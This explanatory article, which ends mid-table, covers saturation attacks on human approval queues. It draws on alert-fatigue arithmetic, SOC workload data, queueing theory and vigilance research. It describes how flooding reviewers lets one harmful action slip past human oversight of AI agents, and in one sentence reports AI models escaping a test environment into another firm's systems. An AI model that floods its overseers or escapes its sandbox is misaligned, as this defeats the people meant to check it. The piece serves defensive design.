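# Flooding Human Approval Queues: Alert Fatigue, Saturation Attacks and the Triage Designs That Resist Them

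## What is an approval queue, and why would an attacker flood it?

An approval queue is a list of proposed actions waiting for a person to allow or refuse them. Organisations use these queues for AI systems whose mistakes could be serious, so that someone looks at each important action before it happens. The safeguard depends on reviewers having enough time and attention to judge each item. Outsiders can use up both by deliberately generating alerts or requests, which is called flooding.

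Suppose a company uses an AI system to defend its network. The system can read logs and gather evidence on its own, but it needs a person's approval to isolate a server, because cutting off the wrong machine could stop the company from taking orders. One analyst is on duty at night. She needs about five minutes to check a request, so she can handle twelve an hour, and on most nights she gets far fewer. Then an attacker who already controls one server triggers harmless events on many others that look like attacks. Within the hour, the AI sends her 300 requests to isolate machines, each with plausible evidence, and only one of them is for the server the attacker is using. Checking them all properly would take her 25 hours, and clearing them within an hour would leave twelve seconds for each.

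In this example, nobody has hacked the AI or talked it into breaking a rule. The example is invented, but its setup follows current official advice. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published guidance on AI for cyber defence in May 2026. It suggests that AI propose containment steps in uncertain cases for human responders to review. It also asks for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions", which surely include isolating a server.

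### Alerts and approvals

The analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's networks, checks alerts and responds to attacks. An alert is an automatic notice that something may be wrong, which a person is supposed to check. Alerts come from software that inspects network traffic, programs on laptops and servers, and central systems that collect logs and apply detection rules to them. There are thousands of SOCs, and no two are organised in exactly the same way, according to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a guide from MITRE, an American non-profit research company.

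Many of them do sort their analysts into tiers, though. In the scheme that *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (2025) sets out, tier 1 analysts, often junior, look at each alert first. Tier 2 investigates the harder cases, tier 3 handles major incidents and hunts for intruders that no alert has revealed, and a tier 4 manager coordinates the work. Triage means deciding which items get reviewed, in what order and by whom. At tier 1, the decision is whether to close an alert or escalate it, a choice that *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes. Escalating an alert means passing it to someone with the authority and time to decide. Tier 1 handles most of the volume so that senior people don't have to, which means a flood reaches the least experienced analysts first.

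AI has begun to do parts of this work, but people usually still make the decision. During the fieldwork for *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers embedded in a working SOC built an AI companion that collected evidence from several systems and drafted reports. Analysts made the final decision because it depended on local knowledge of the organisation. A tool like this shortens each review, but the review still needs someone with that knowledge.

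An alert queue and an approval queue can look identical on a screen, and the same person may work through both, but neglect has different effects in each. An alert holds nothing up. If nobody reads it, the network carries on as before, and the organisation loses whatever the alert would have revealed. An approval request stands between a system and an action, so leaving it unread also settles something. In a fail-closed system the action stays blocked when no reviewer answers, and in a fail-open system it goes ahead. Neither default is safe for every action. A blocked request to isolate a server leaves the intruder connected, while a payment that goes through unread may itself be the fraud. (What a system should do with unanswered requests is a design problem in its own right.)

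### Why most alarms are false

Arithmetic explains why review queues tend to fill with harmless items even without an attacker's help. A hit is an alarm raised for a real attack, a miss is a real attack that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm with no attack behind it. Precision is the fraction of alarms that are hits, and the false alarm share is the fraction that are false alarms. Prevalence is the fraction of reviewed items that are real threats, so if analysts review every alarm and nothing else, the prevalence in their queue equals the detector's precision.

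The term "false alarm rate" is confusing because papers define it differently. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found some papers that divide false alarms by all harmless events, some that divide them by all alarms, and some whose formulas count missed attacks instead. The first quantity is more clearly called the false positive rate, and the second is the false alarm share. The same detector can have a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a false alarm share of 98 percent.

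Stefan Axelsson showed how in 2000. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that logs a million records a day. If an average intrusion touches ten records, that makes 100,000 events to judge, and he assumed that two of them are intrusions. The chance that an alarm is real then follows from Bayes' theorem, with I for an intrusion and A for an alarm:

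P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [ P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I) ]

Here P(I) is 2 in 100,000, P(A | I) is the fraction of intrusions that the detector catches, and P(A | not I) is the false positive rate. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand. It will raise about 100 false alarms and two real ones a day, so about 2 percent of its alarms will be real. The table gives the same calculation for better detectors.

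| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 2 | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 67% |

Catching more attacks hardly improves precision. At one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, a detector that finds only 70 percent of intrusions still has a precision of 58 percent. The false positive rate affects precision much more because harmless events far outnumber attacks. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they overlook this and expect an accurate detector to produce mostly accurate alarms.

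Axelsson's inputs were reasonable guesses, and a real network will have different ones, but his conclusion holds for a wide range of values because it requires only that attacks be rare. Attacks are rare in practice. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement at one large SOC that linked only about 0.01 percent of daily alerts to true attacks.

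The volume of traffic makes the problem worse. Erbacher started from a published figure of 2.5 terabytes a day for one network's inbound traffic in 2011 and calculated that this was roughly 120 million packets an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37 percent of them, close to the best rate researchers were reporting, would produce some 443,000 false alarms an hour. At twelve alerts per analyst per hour, checking them would take about 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation treats each packet as a separate alarm, and Erbacher grants that tools which judge whole sessions do better, so the staffing figure is best read as an order of magnitude. Even so, it shows why no organisation can hire enough analysts to review everything a detector flags.

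Flooding exploits the same arithmetic. In Axelsson's installation, the best detector in the table raises three alarms a day, two of them real. If an attacker stages 300 feints that set off the detector, the daily total rises to 303 alarms, still with only two real intrusions, and precision falls from 67 percent to below 1 percent. The detector would score just as well as before in a test on ordinary traffic, so error rates measured on such traffic are a poor guide to what reviewers will face during a flood.

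### Careless, late or never asked

Too many requests can defeat review by making reviewers answer carelessly or late, or by leading the organisation to stop asking them. People often call all three failures alert fatigue, but the term properly means the decline in attention and response that follows many alerts, most of them unimportant.

Carelessness is the most familiar. The reviewer still answers, but approves or dismisses by reflex. Part of the explanation is habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. Burglars understood the effect before computer networks existed. Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the observation that guards grow lax about an alarm system during working hours, when they are used to false alarms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a newer version, known as approval fatigue, in which users of AI agents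 approve prompt after prompt to keep the agent working and gradually stop paying attention to what they are approving. The reflex probably depends on what the reviewer is used to, so an analyst who sees mostly false alarms will drift towards dismissing alerts, and a user who sees mostly harmless requests will drift towards approving them. In the server example, dismissing everything leaves the intruder connected, and approving everything takes 299 healthy machines offline.

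An alert reviewer can still be too late. If the analyst in the example spends her five minutes on each request and works through them in random order, she will reach the one that matters after about twelve and a half hours on average, even if every judgement she makes along the way is correct. This is saturation, where items arrive faster than she can judge them properly, and it forces a reviewer to give up some care or some speed. Ndichu and colleagues include both problems in their formal definition of alert fatigue, which sets in when the share of alerts that never get a decision, the false positive rate, or the drop in an analyst's accuracy over a shift exceeds what the site can tolerate. That definition is sensible for monitoring a SOC, but it combines problems that need different solutions, since rest may restore an analyst's accuracy but does not reduce a backlog.

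The third failure happens away from the queue, when someone in charge decides that the noise is unbearable and silences its source. In a SOC this often takes the form of an exclusion, an exception written into a detection rule so that it stops alerting in certain circumstances. A narrow exclusion is good practice because it can remove a benign trigger, an alert that correctly matches its rule but has a legitimate explanation, such as an administrator's nightly maintenance. Broad exclusions are more dangerous. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways analysts cope with a stream of poor alerts, and warn that capable attackers can exploit the resulting blind spots. Users of AI agents have a blunter option, a setting that approves every action without a prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble, and this setting played a part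 in 80 of them. The users turned it on because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session. Those reports cannot show how common the setting is among people who had no trouble. Silencing is especially attractive to an attacker because an exclusion stays in place until someone remembers to remove it, whereas a tired reviewer recovers and a backlog eventually clears.

Evidence about one of these failures is a poor guide to the others. Experiments on attention help explain carelessness, and counts of alerts and staff help explain lateness. Understanding silencing requires records of what people switched off and why.

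### Why a deferential AI is exposed

A deferential AI is built to get human approval before consequential actions and to accept refusal. Governments now recommend building agents this way. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain advise organisations to prevent agents from carrying out high-impact actions "without prior human approval". They say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval, and that the agent should stop and escalate to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for approval points in July, after OpenAI models left their test environment during an evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

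The case for this advice is strong, since agents make mistakes and some are hard to undo. But each recommendation adds items to somebody's queue, and the rule about uncertainty lets outsiders influence how many. An attacker who can make ordinary events look ambiguous can cause a cautious agent to send a steady stream of requests. A person also needs minutes to recognize a deception that software can create in moments.

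Flooding an approval queue is similar to a sponge attack, which the six agencies warn can exhaust an agent's computing power, memory or paid calls to other services. Flooding exhausts human reviewers instead, and they are harder to replace. A company can rent more servers within minutes, but it takes months to train an analyst to know which odd-looking server belongs to the payroll department.

Letting the defensive AI isolate servers by itself would remove the approval queue, but the attacker's 299 feints would then take 299 healthy machines offline with no reviewer to stop it. That risk may still be worth taking for small actions, and the Australian Signals Directorate accepts autonomous action where it is narrow in scope, approved in advance and reversible. For other actions, safety still depends on human attention, which is limited and which an attacker can use up.

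Reviewers can be overwhelmed even without an attacker. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this oversight saturation in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. Agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow, and the activity compounds with every agent added. Reviewers come to over-trust the output and lose their own grasp of the task. Repeated requests wear down their scrutiny until approval becomes a reflex, and over time they may lose the skills that the job requires. The load they describe comes from the organisation's own agents doing ordinary work. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) also treats reviewer fatigue as an attack surface, which an adversary can exploit by burying one malicious action among many harmless ones.

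A small increase in requests can overload an organisation that is already near its limit, and its managers may not know how near they are. Reid and colleagues point out that saturation can persist for a long time before any particular failure gets through. The most obvious statistics can even improve in the meantime, because a reviewer who has stopped reading requests clears them faster than one who still reads them. They therefore recommend that organisations track several signs together, including how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often reviewers overrule the agent and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. They also recommend setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, but give no figure.

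## How many alerts can a security team review?

Few organisations publish figures on their security teams' workload. One exception is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), a research centre at the University of Illinois with more than 17,000 active users and a SOC of nine people. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares four years of alerts from NCSA's network-monitoring tool, 115 million in total, with the SOC's forensic reports on successful attacks.

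The tool raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020. The average was between 24,000 and 25,000 from December 2020 to July 2022, after the centre had improved its rules and started blocking some suspicious addresses automatically. Daily counts varied a lot. They jumped in early 2018, when a new variant of the Mirai botnet (a network of hijacked devices) scanned the centre's addresses, and again in early 2022, partly because of scanning for a newly disclosed flaw in Log4j, a common software component.

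For the later period, Yang and colleagues also worked out what lay behind the alerts.

| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

Three attacks produced all 1,114 alerts in the first row, and one of them produced 1,101. In that attack, an intruder took over a database server at 3:42 one morning in November 2021 and used it to scan other computers and guess passwords. The first alert came two minutes later. It took an analyst until 7:11 to recognise the attack and cut the server off, although the server had raised 1,100 alerts and the average machine on that network raised only 0.14 in four hours. The other two attacks produced 13 alerts between them, about one in every million that the tool raised during those nineteen months.

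The shares for failed attempts and benign triggers are minimums, because Yang and colleagues counted a failed attempt only if the automatic system had blocked it, and a benign trigger only if the evidence was clear. Two of the SOC's analysts had to help them go through the alerts category by category. Outside firms that the centre had hired to test its defences caused 2.7 million of the benign triggers, and failures in the monitoring tool's logging caused another 2.6 million. The most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the blocking system and never documented.

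Reading every alert still wouldn't have revealed every attack. The SOC confirmed 11 successful attacks during the four years, and the network alerts gave no warning of four of them. In all four, the intruder used an existing user's account. Some of the intruders then took only a few credentials or documents, or sent a few phishing emails, activity that is hard to spot in network traffic. Users reported two of these attacks, and other people or tools found the other two.

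These figures come from one unusual site. NCSA keeps part of its network open to researchers elsewhere, so legitimate connections can come from anywhere in the world. A company with a strict firewall would probably see a different mix of alerts. The count also leaves out alerts from software on individual computers, so the SOC's full load was higher. Eleven attacks are far too few to estimate reliably how many attacks network alerts miss in general. The team is a typical size, though. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an annual survey from a security training organisation, found that two to ten people was the most common size for a fully staffed SOC.

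### Two people on duty

If each alert takes one minute to check, 24,000 alerts a day require 400 hours of work, or fifty eight-hour shifts. Nine people who each work forty hours a week supply 360 hours a week. If the team covers nights and weekends, as NCSA's does, those hours are spread over the 168 hours in a week, so about two people are on duty at a time on average. If they did nothing but check alerts and took no holidays or sick leave, the nine could check about 3,100 alerts a day, or 13 percent of the total.

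One minute per alert is probably too short. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues watched five junior analysts at a commercial SOC carry out 400 investigations while thinking aloud (*A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, 2025). The analysts took a median of four actions per alert, and eight when the alert belonged to a real attack. An action might be finding the log of a connection or checking whether an outside address was known to be malicious. An analyst who has seen the same harmless alert many times might manage four actions in a minute, but probably not eight. At five minutes an alert, NCSA's nine people could check about 600 a day, which is less than 3 percent of the total.

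Fifty shifts is an overestimate in one respect, because analysts don't have to judge alerts one at a time. Of the 1,101 alerts from the database attack, 1,069 were the same kind and came from the same server, so an analyst could have judged them together. Software can do much of this grouping. But the automatic blocking at NCSA dealt with only 45 percent of alerts in the later period, and reviewing the remaining 13,800 or so a day would take 29 shifts at a minute each. Software has to group, rank or discard most of those too before a team of this size can review the rest.

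Security teams also have to investigate attacks, which leaves them less time to review new alerts. About two thirds of NCSA's documented attacks needed at least two analysts, and for the 28 recent attacks with usable dates, the investigation afterwards took 53 days on average.

### What analysts mean by "99% false positives"

Analysts often describe their alarms as almost entirely false. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs, five of them British. The 99% is one lead analyst's estimate, not a measurement, for a single SOC where staff still had to look at every alarm. Other practitioners' numbers varied widely. One survey respondent found a real threat in one of every 100 alerts investigated, and another found 50 in 200.

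The interviews show that a "false" alarm can be a correct detection. An incident responder told Alahmadi and colleagues that most alarms in a SOC were benign triggers, and two people from other SOCs made similar points without using the term. One of them, a manager, described a rule that correctly finds computers running outdated versions of Java. Many companies keep such versions for years, so the rule produces a huge number of alarms that nobody will act on.

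On this view, a false alarm is a mistake by the tool, while a benign trigger is a correct alert whose cause the organisation has decided to live with. A vendor can fix a bad rule but can't know that a particular old server is due to be retired next month, so a more accurate detector would still raise the alarm, and somebody who knows the organisation would still have to dismiss it. Many analysts complain of too many alarms, yet Kokulu and colleagues found that analysts did not consider false positives a serious problem. Alahmadi and colleagues set out to explain this puzzle, and the distinction between false alarms and benign triggers helps to do so.

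Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that the 99 percent was mostly benign triggers. Their conclusion rests on what a few people remembered from their work, but the NCSA count gives it some independent support, since at least 49 percent of the alerts there were benign triggers. It is not always clear whether an alert is a benign trigger. One customer in the interviews sells a drop-leaf table, and "drop table" is a database command that deletes data, so each sale sets off an alarm for an attack on the database. The text matches the rule, but nobody has sent the database a command. The analysts cannot turn the rule off, because the next match might be a real attack.

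Analysts often lack knowledge of the organisation when they need it. At one SOC, analysts spent time on a surge of unfamiliar network traffic that came from a new security tool, which nobody had mentioned to them even though the networking team sat next to them. The problem is worse for analysts at companies that monitor other firms' networks, because they see only what the customer chooses to share. To be safe, and partly because they fear appearing incompetent, some of them pass doubtful alarms on to the customer, who then has to review them.

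### Surveys of overload

Good figures on the share of alerts that go uninvestigated across the industry are hard to find. The strongest recent survey, *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026), had 444 respondents who work in security monitoring or operations. They most often named a lack of skilled staff as their main challenge, at 14 percent. The survey doesn't report the share of alerts that go uninvestigated. SOCs may not know it themselves, because the measure they most often report, for the tenth year running, is the number of incidents handled. Crowley points out that this measures how busy a SOC is, not whether it caught the right threats.

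More dramatic figures circulate, but they have weaker support. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) says the 2025 SANS survey found that two thirds of teams cannot keep pace and that nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations. Neither figure appears in Crowley's report on that survey. The SANS Institute, which published Fuchs's paper, says the company TandemTrace sponsored it.

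TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026) reports another survey, in which the average SOC received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven people to handle them, and investigated 37 percent. Crogl, which sponsored the survey, sells an AI platform for SOCs and benefits if the problem looks large. At about 1,600 investigations a day, seven people working eight hours on nothing else would have about two minutes for each. Either software did part of the work or "investigated" included a quick glance. The survey points in the same direction as the NCSA data, but it isn't enough to show that SOCs in general investigate 37 percent of their alerts.

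The evidence on exhaustion is better, though less specific to alerts. ISC2 (2025), a professional association for cybersecurity workers, found in its annual workforce study that 47 percent of respondents felt overwhelmed by their workload and 48 percent felt exhausted from trying to keep up with new threats and technologies. Many respondents do not review alerts for a living, and those who do may be exhausted for reasons unrelated to the queue.

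In an early 2026 survey of 380 professionals, reported by Cybersecurity Dive, 44 percent had seen colleagues taken off long-term work to deal with emergencies because of a shortage of skilled staff. This can prolong an overload, because improving detection rules is long-term work, and a team that keeps putting it off will keep receiving alerts that better rules would have prevented.

### Why delay grows faster than the load

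Daily totals hide another problem, which is that a reviewer can have enough time on average and still answer much too late. Suppose one person decides 30 approval requests an hour, at an average of two minutes each. Requests arrive at random moments and some take longer than others. In the standard single-server model of a queue, the average time from a request's arrival to its decision is

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

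where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can decide in an hour and λ is the number that arrive. The average number of requests in hand, including the one under review, is λ times W.

| Arrivals an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision | Average number in hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes | 1 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |

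The delay grows quickly because a reviewer cannot save idle minutes for later. Requests sometimes arrive in clusters by chance. At 15 an hour, the reviewer can clear a cluster during the next quiet spell, but at 29 there are hardly any quiet spells, so the next cluster arrives before the last one is cleared. At exactly 30 an hour, the average delay never settles and the queue tends to keep growing, even though the reviewer could in principle keep up with the requests.

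An attacker therefore doesn't need to exceed the reviewer's capacity to cause long delays. Two extra requests an hour triple the average delay, from 20 minutes to an hour, if the normal load is 27 an hour, but add only about 37 seconds if it is 15. Spare capacity protects well against small increases. With a second equally fast reviewer on the same queue, the average delay at 29 requests an hour falls from an hour to under three minutes. Spare capacity is much less effective against a flood that doubles or triples the number of requests.

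A short surge also delays decisions long after it ends. Suppose the single reviewer, who can decide 30 requests an hour, normally gets 15 an hour and then receives 60 an hour for two hours. The reviewer decides 60 of those 120 requests, leaving a backlog of 60, so a request that arrives at the end of the surge has two hours of work ahead of it. Once arrivals return to 15 an hour, the backlog shrinks by 15 an hour and takes four hours to clear. If the normal load were 27 an hour, the backlog would shrink by only three an hour and take twenty hours to clear.

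These figures come from a simplified model in which requests arrive independently and the reviewer takes them in order and never rests. The averages describe a queue that has settled, which would take days at 29 arrivals an hour, so waits would usually be shorter on a night shift that starts with an empty queue. But real alerts often share a cause, as they did during the Mirai and Log4j scans at NCSA, and bunched arrivals make waits longer than the formula predicts. The model also leaves out that a tired reviewer may hurry.

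### Alerts that came before a breach

A delay of this kind contributed to a breach at Capita, a British outsourcing company, in 2023. A high-priority alert appeared within ten minutes of the break-in. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that Capita took 58 hours to respond properly, against a target of one hour, and that its SOC was understaffed (*Capita fined £14m for data breach affecting over 6m people*, 2025). According to Inside Privacy's summary of the decision, *ICO Fines Capita £14 Million Over 2023 Data Breach*, the SOC apparently had one analyst per shift and had often missed its target for such alerts well before the attack. Staff also failed to classify and escalate the alert correctly, so a shortage of time may not explain the whole delay.

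The best-known case is the theft of some 40 million payment card records and up to 70 million other customer records from Target, an American retailer, in late 2013. The Senate Commerce Committee staff report *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) describes how the breach unfolded. Much of the report relies on press coverage, particularly Bloomberg Businessweek's reporting on the alerts.

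The intruders entered Target's network on 12 November with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor. On 30 November they installed software to move card data out of the network, and Target's FireEye detection system raised urgent alerts. It raised more when the intruders updated the software around midnight on 2 December. Target's antivirus program had also detected malicious behaviour on the same server around 28 November. The intruders began moving the data out on 2 December, so the first FireEye alerts came early enough for Target to prevent the theft. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on 12 December.

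FireEye's system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to. Alahmadi and colleagues call this a common choice, since most SOCs have learned from false alarms to distrust automatic actions that might disrupt the business. In effect, the deletion required a person's approval and failed closed, so the malware stayed in place when nobody approved its removal.

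Target acknowledged in Senate testimony in March 2014 that its systems had detected some of the intruders' activity and passed it to the SOC, where security staff evaluated it. At the time, the SOC was opening dozens of cases a day for further assessment. Alahmadi and colleagues add that analysts in Bangalore escalated the FireEye alarm to a second SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action.

The reason Target's team did not act on the alert is less certain. The alert had only the generic name "malware.binary", and Senate Commerce Committee staff suggested that the team could have taken it for a false positive if the system raised alarms often. The staff had no direct evidence of what the analysts were thinking. If they were right, the problem was how the team judged the alert, and a shorter queue alone might not have prevented the breach.

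The intruders sent the stolen data out between ten in the morning and six in the evening, presumably to make it harder to notice among the traffic of a busy shopping day. Nothing in the Senate staff's account suggests that they flooded the SOC on purpose.

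## How do false alarms and rare threats change a reviewer's judgement?

Senate staff suspected that Target's analysts had mistaken a real alert for another false positive. Psychologists have studied such mistakes, mostly with volunteers in laboratories, and found several separate causes. People lose trust in an alarm that is often wrong, and their attention slips during a long watch. They also become less willing to report a threat when threats are rare, even if no alarm has ever misled them. A flood of harmless alerts could cause all three problems at once, but a remedy for one may not help with another.

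### Trust in alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz described what he called the false alarm effect in a 1984 book. In his experiments, he warned volunteers that an electric shock was coming, cancelled it, and later warned them again. They showed weaker signs of fear the second time, so even one cancelled threat made the warning somewhat less credible.

James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton measured action rather than fear in a 1995 experiment, in which volunteers worked on a demanding task while alarms of varying reliability went off. About 90 percent of the volunteers matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering more often when the alarm was usually right. The other 10 percent answered nearly all of the alarms or nearly none. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reviews later experiments in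 which people who were told beforehand that an alarm was right 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time also responded at about those rates.

Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is a poor strategy. If one alarm in four is real and a person answers one in four at random, she misses three quarters of the real alarms. She makes the right choice 62.5 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if she ignored every alarm. Answering every alarm would at least catch all the real ones. An analyst who carried the habit over to a queue where 1 percent of alerts are real would look at one alert in a hundred.

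Analysts probably don't behave that badly, because they can usually check an alert before deciding how to respond. Layman and Roden's review suggests that when people can verify an unreliable alarm, they tend to do so, and distrust makes them slower. When they can't verify it, they drift towards obeying every alarm or ignoring every alarm. A flood weakens this protection by taking away the time to check. Roden (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, cites an experiment by Bliss and Dunn in which the combination of more alarms and a higher share of false alarms made people respond less often, less accurately and more slowly.

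False alarms can also affect how people behave when no alarm sounds. The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well while it stays silent. In 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested how false alarms and missed faults affect each. They had 32 students do a tracking task while an automated aid helped them monitor a system for faults. An aid that missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance, while one that raised false alarms reduced both and hurt overall performance more.

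A person supervising a deferential AI relies on it, in Meyer's sense, when she assumes that the actions it took without asking were harmless. If the 2007 result carries over, needless requests would make her doubt that assumption too, and she would spend time checking the AI's routine work as well as its requests. This is a guess, because nobody in these experiments was supervising an AI.

### Attention over a long watch

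In 1948 Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more of the jumps as time went on. Hundreds of laboratory studies have since found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, and it sometimes begins within five minutes, according to *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*. That paper found only a very small decline, however, in a task that required more thought.

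Detection declined more clearly in a simulated security task. In *Cyber Vigilance*, Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues (2016) asked 24 volunteers to watch a scrolling list of internet addresses and port numbers for 40 minutes. The volunteers had to press a key within three seconds whenever a new entry matched one already on the screen. The list changed either 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5 or 20 percent of the changes contained a match. On average, the volunteers caught about 80 percent of matches in each of the first three ten-minute periods and 69 percent in the last.

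Pace and rarity mattered more than time. The table gives the share of matches that each group of six volunteers caught.

| Changes a minute | When 5% contained a match | When 20% contained a match |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 89% | 89% |
| 16 | 56% | 77% |

At the slower pace, rarity made no difference. At the faster pace, volunteers who saw few matches missed nearly half of them. With so few people in each group, the evidence that pace and rarity reinforce each other narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The pattern is still worrying, because a flood of harmless items both speeds up the queue and makes real threats rarer. Sawyer and colleagues warned of a "prevalence denial attack", in which an adversary generates signals that software flags and people can easily dismiss, so that defenders become worse at spotting real threats, but they did not test the idea.

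The volunteers' task was harder than most reviewers' in one respect, because a match disappeared as the list scrolled, whereas an alert or approval request usually waits until somebody deals with it. The results therefore apply best to analysts who watch a live feed and to approval queues where requests expire.

### Why people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed in 2005 that people miss more targets when targets are rare, even if each image stays on the screen until they answer. Their volunteers searched simulated baggage images and missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when 1 percent did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments that found this low-prevalence effect with mammograms, skin lesions and driving hazards. The effect also occurs in trained radiologists and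 airport security officers.

Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, separates two possible explanations. In the model, each item gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Threats look more suspicious than harmless items on average, but the two overlap, so the reviewer needs a cut-off above which she calls an item a threat. She might miss rare threats because she has become worse at telling the two kinds of item apart, or because she has raised her cut-off. Researchers calculate both quantities from H, the share of threats she catches, and F, her false positive rate:

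d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means the reviewer tells threats from harmless items more easily. A higher c means she demands more evidence before calling something a threat.

Raising the cut-off when threats are rare can be perfectly sensible. If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, a reviewer makes the fewest mistakes overall by setting

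c = ln[ (1 − p) / p ] / d′

where p is the prevalence. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2, who is fairly good at the task. When half of the items are threats, her best cut-off catches 84 percent of them. When 1 percent are threats, the best cut-off catches only 10 percent, because any lower cut-off would add more false positives than it saved misses. The answer changes if misses are worse. If missing a threat is 99 times as bad as a false positive, her best cut-off at 1 percent prevalence catches 84 percent again. So a reviewer who misses most rare threats may be paying full attention and following the wrong priorities, for example because her manager complains about needless escalations and never hears about misses.

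Experiments suggest that rarity mainly changes the cut-off, which is how much evidence people need before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a task with rare targets to one where about half of the items contained a target. Rarity raised the cut-off by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, and had no reliable effect on d′, the ability to tell targets from other items. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies reported the largest shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data, but rarity almost certainly raises the cut-off.

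Feedback made the shift larger. People who learned after every item whether they had been right became more reluctant to report a target than people who got no feedback. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare targets are from a long run of confirmed "nothing there" answers. Without feedback, the effect sometimes disappears, and in some sorting tasks it reverses. In one such task, people judging whether dots were blue called more purplish dots blue as blue dots became rarer. Analysts rarely learn the outcome of each alert, which may protect them a little from this shift but also denies them the chance to learn from mistakes.

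People also seem to be affected by how rare each kind of target is, not only by how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A SOC that sees plenty of real phishing may therefore still miss a rare kind of intrusion. At NCSA, alerts from successful attacks made up about 0.01 percent of all alerts, which is rarer than almost anything psychologists have tested.

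In the experiments in *You shall not pass*, people comparing faces with identity documents made more mistakes on whichever kind of case was rarer, whether 20 percent of the pairs were mismatches or 20 percent were matches. The same bias may contribute to the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe among users of AI agents. Some of the resulting errors come from habit rather than poor judgement, because people get used to pressing one button and press it before they have finished looking.

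### Two experiments with security threats

Layman and Roden tested whether a higher share of false alarms makes people worse at judging security alerts. They recruited 52 people, mostly students, and analysed results from 51. Each participant played a junior analyst and decided whether to escalate 50 "impossible travel" alarms, which flag logins to the same account from two distant cities within too short a time to travel between them. Half of the alarms were false for 25 participants, and 86 percent were false for the other 26.

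Roden and Layman (2020) built the alarms in *Cry Wolf* from real ones at their university. A typical true alarm showed logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, both through ordinary home internet providers. A typical false one had an innocent explanation, such as a traveller's phone connecting through its home country. Participants had a written guide to such explanations and a table of travel times, and could take as long as they liked. Nobody told them how reliable the alarms were or whether their answers were right.

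| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of true alarms caught | 83% | 86% |
| Median precision of escalations | 80% | 33% |
| Median time for the whole task | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Mean share of decisions that were correct | 75% | 76% |

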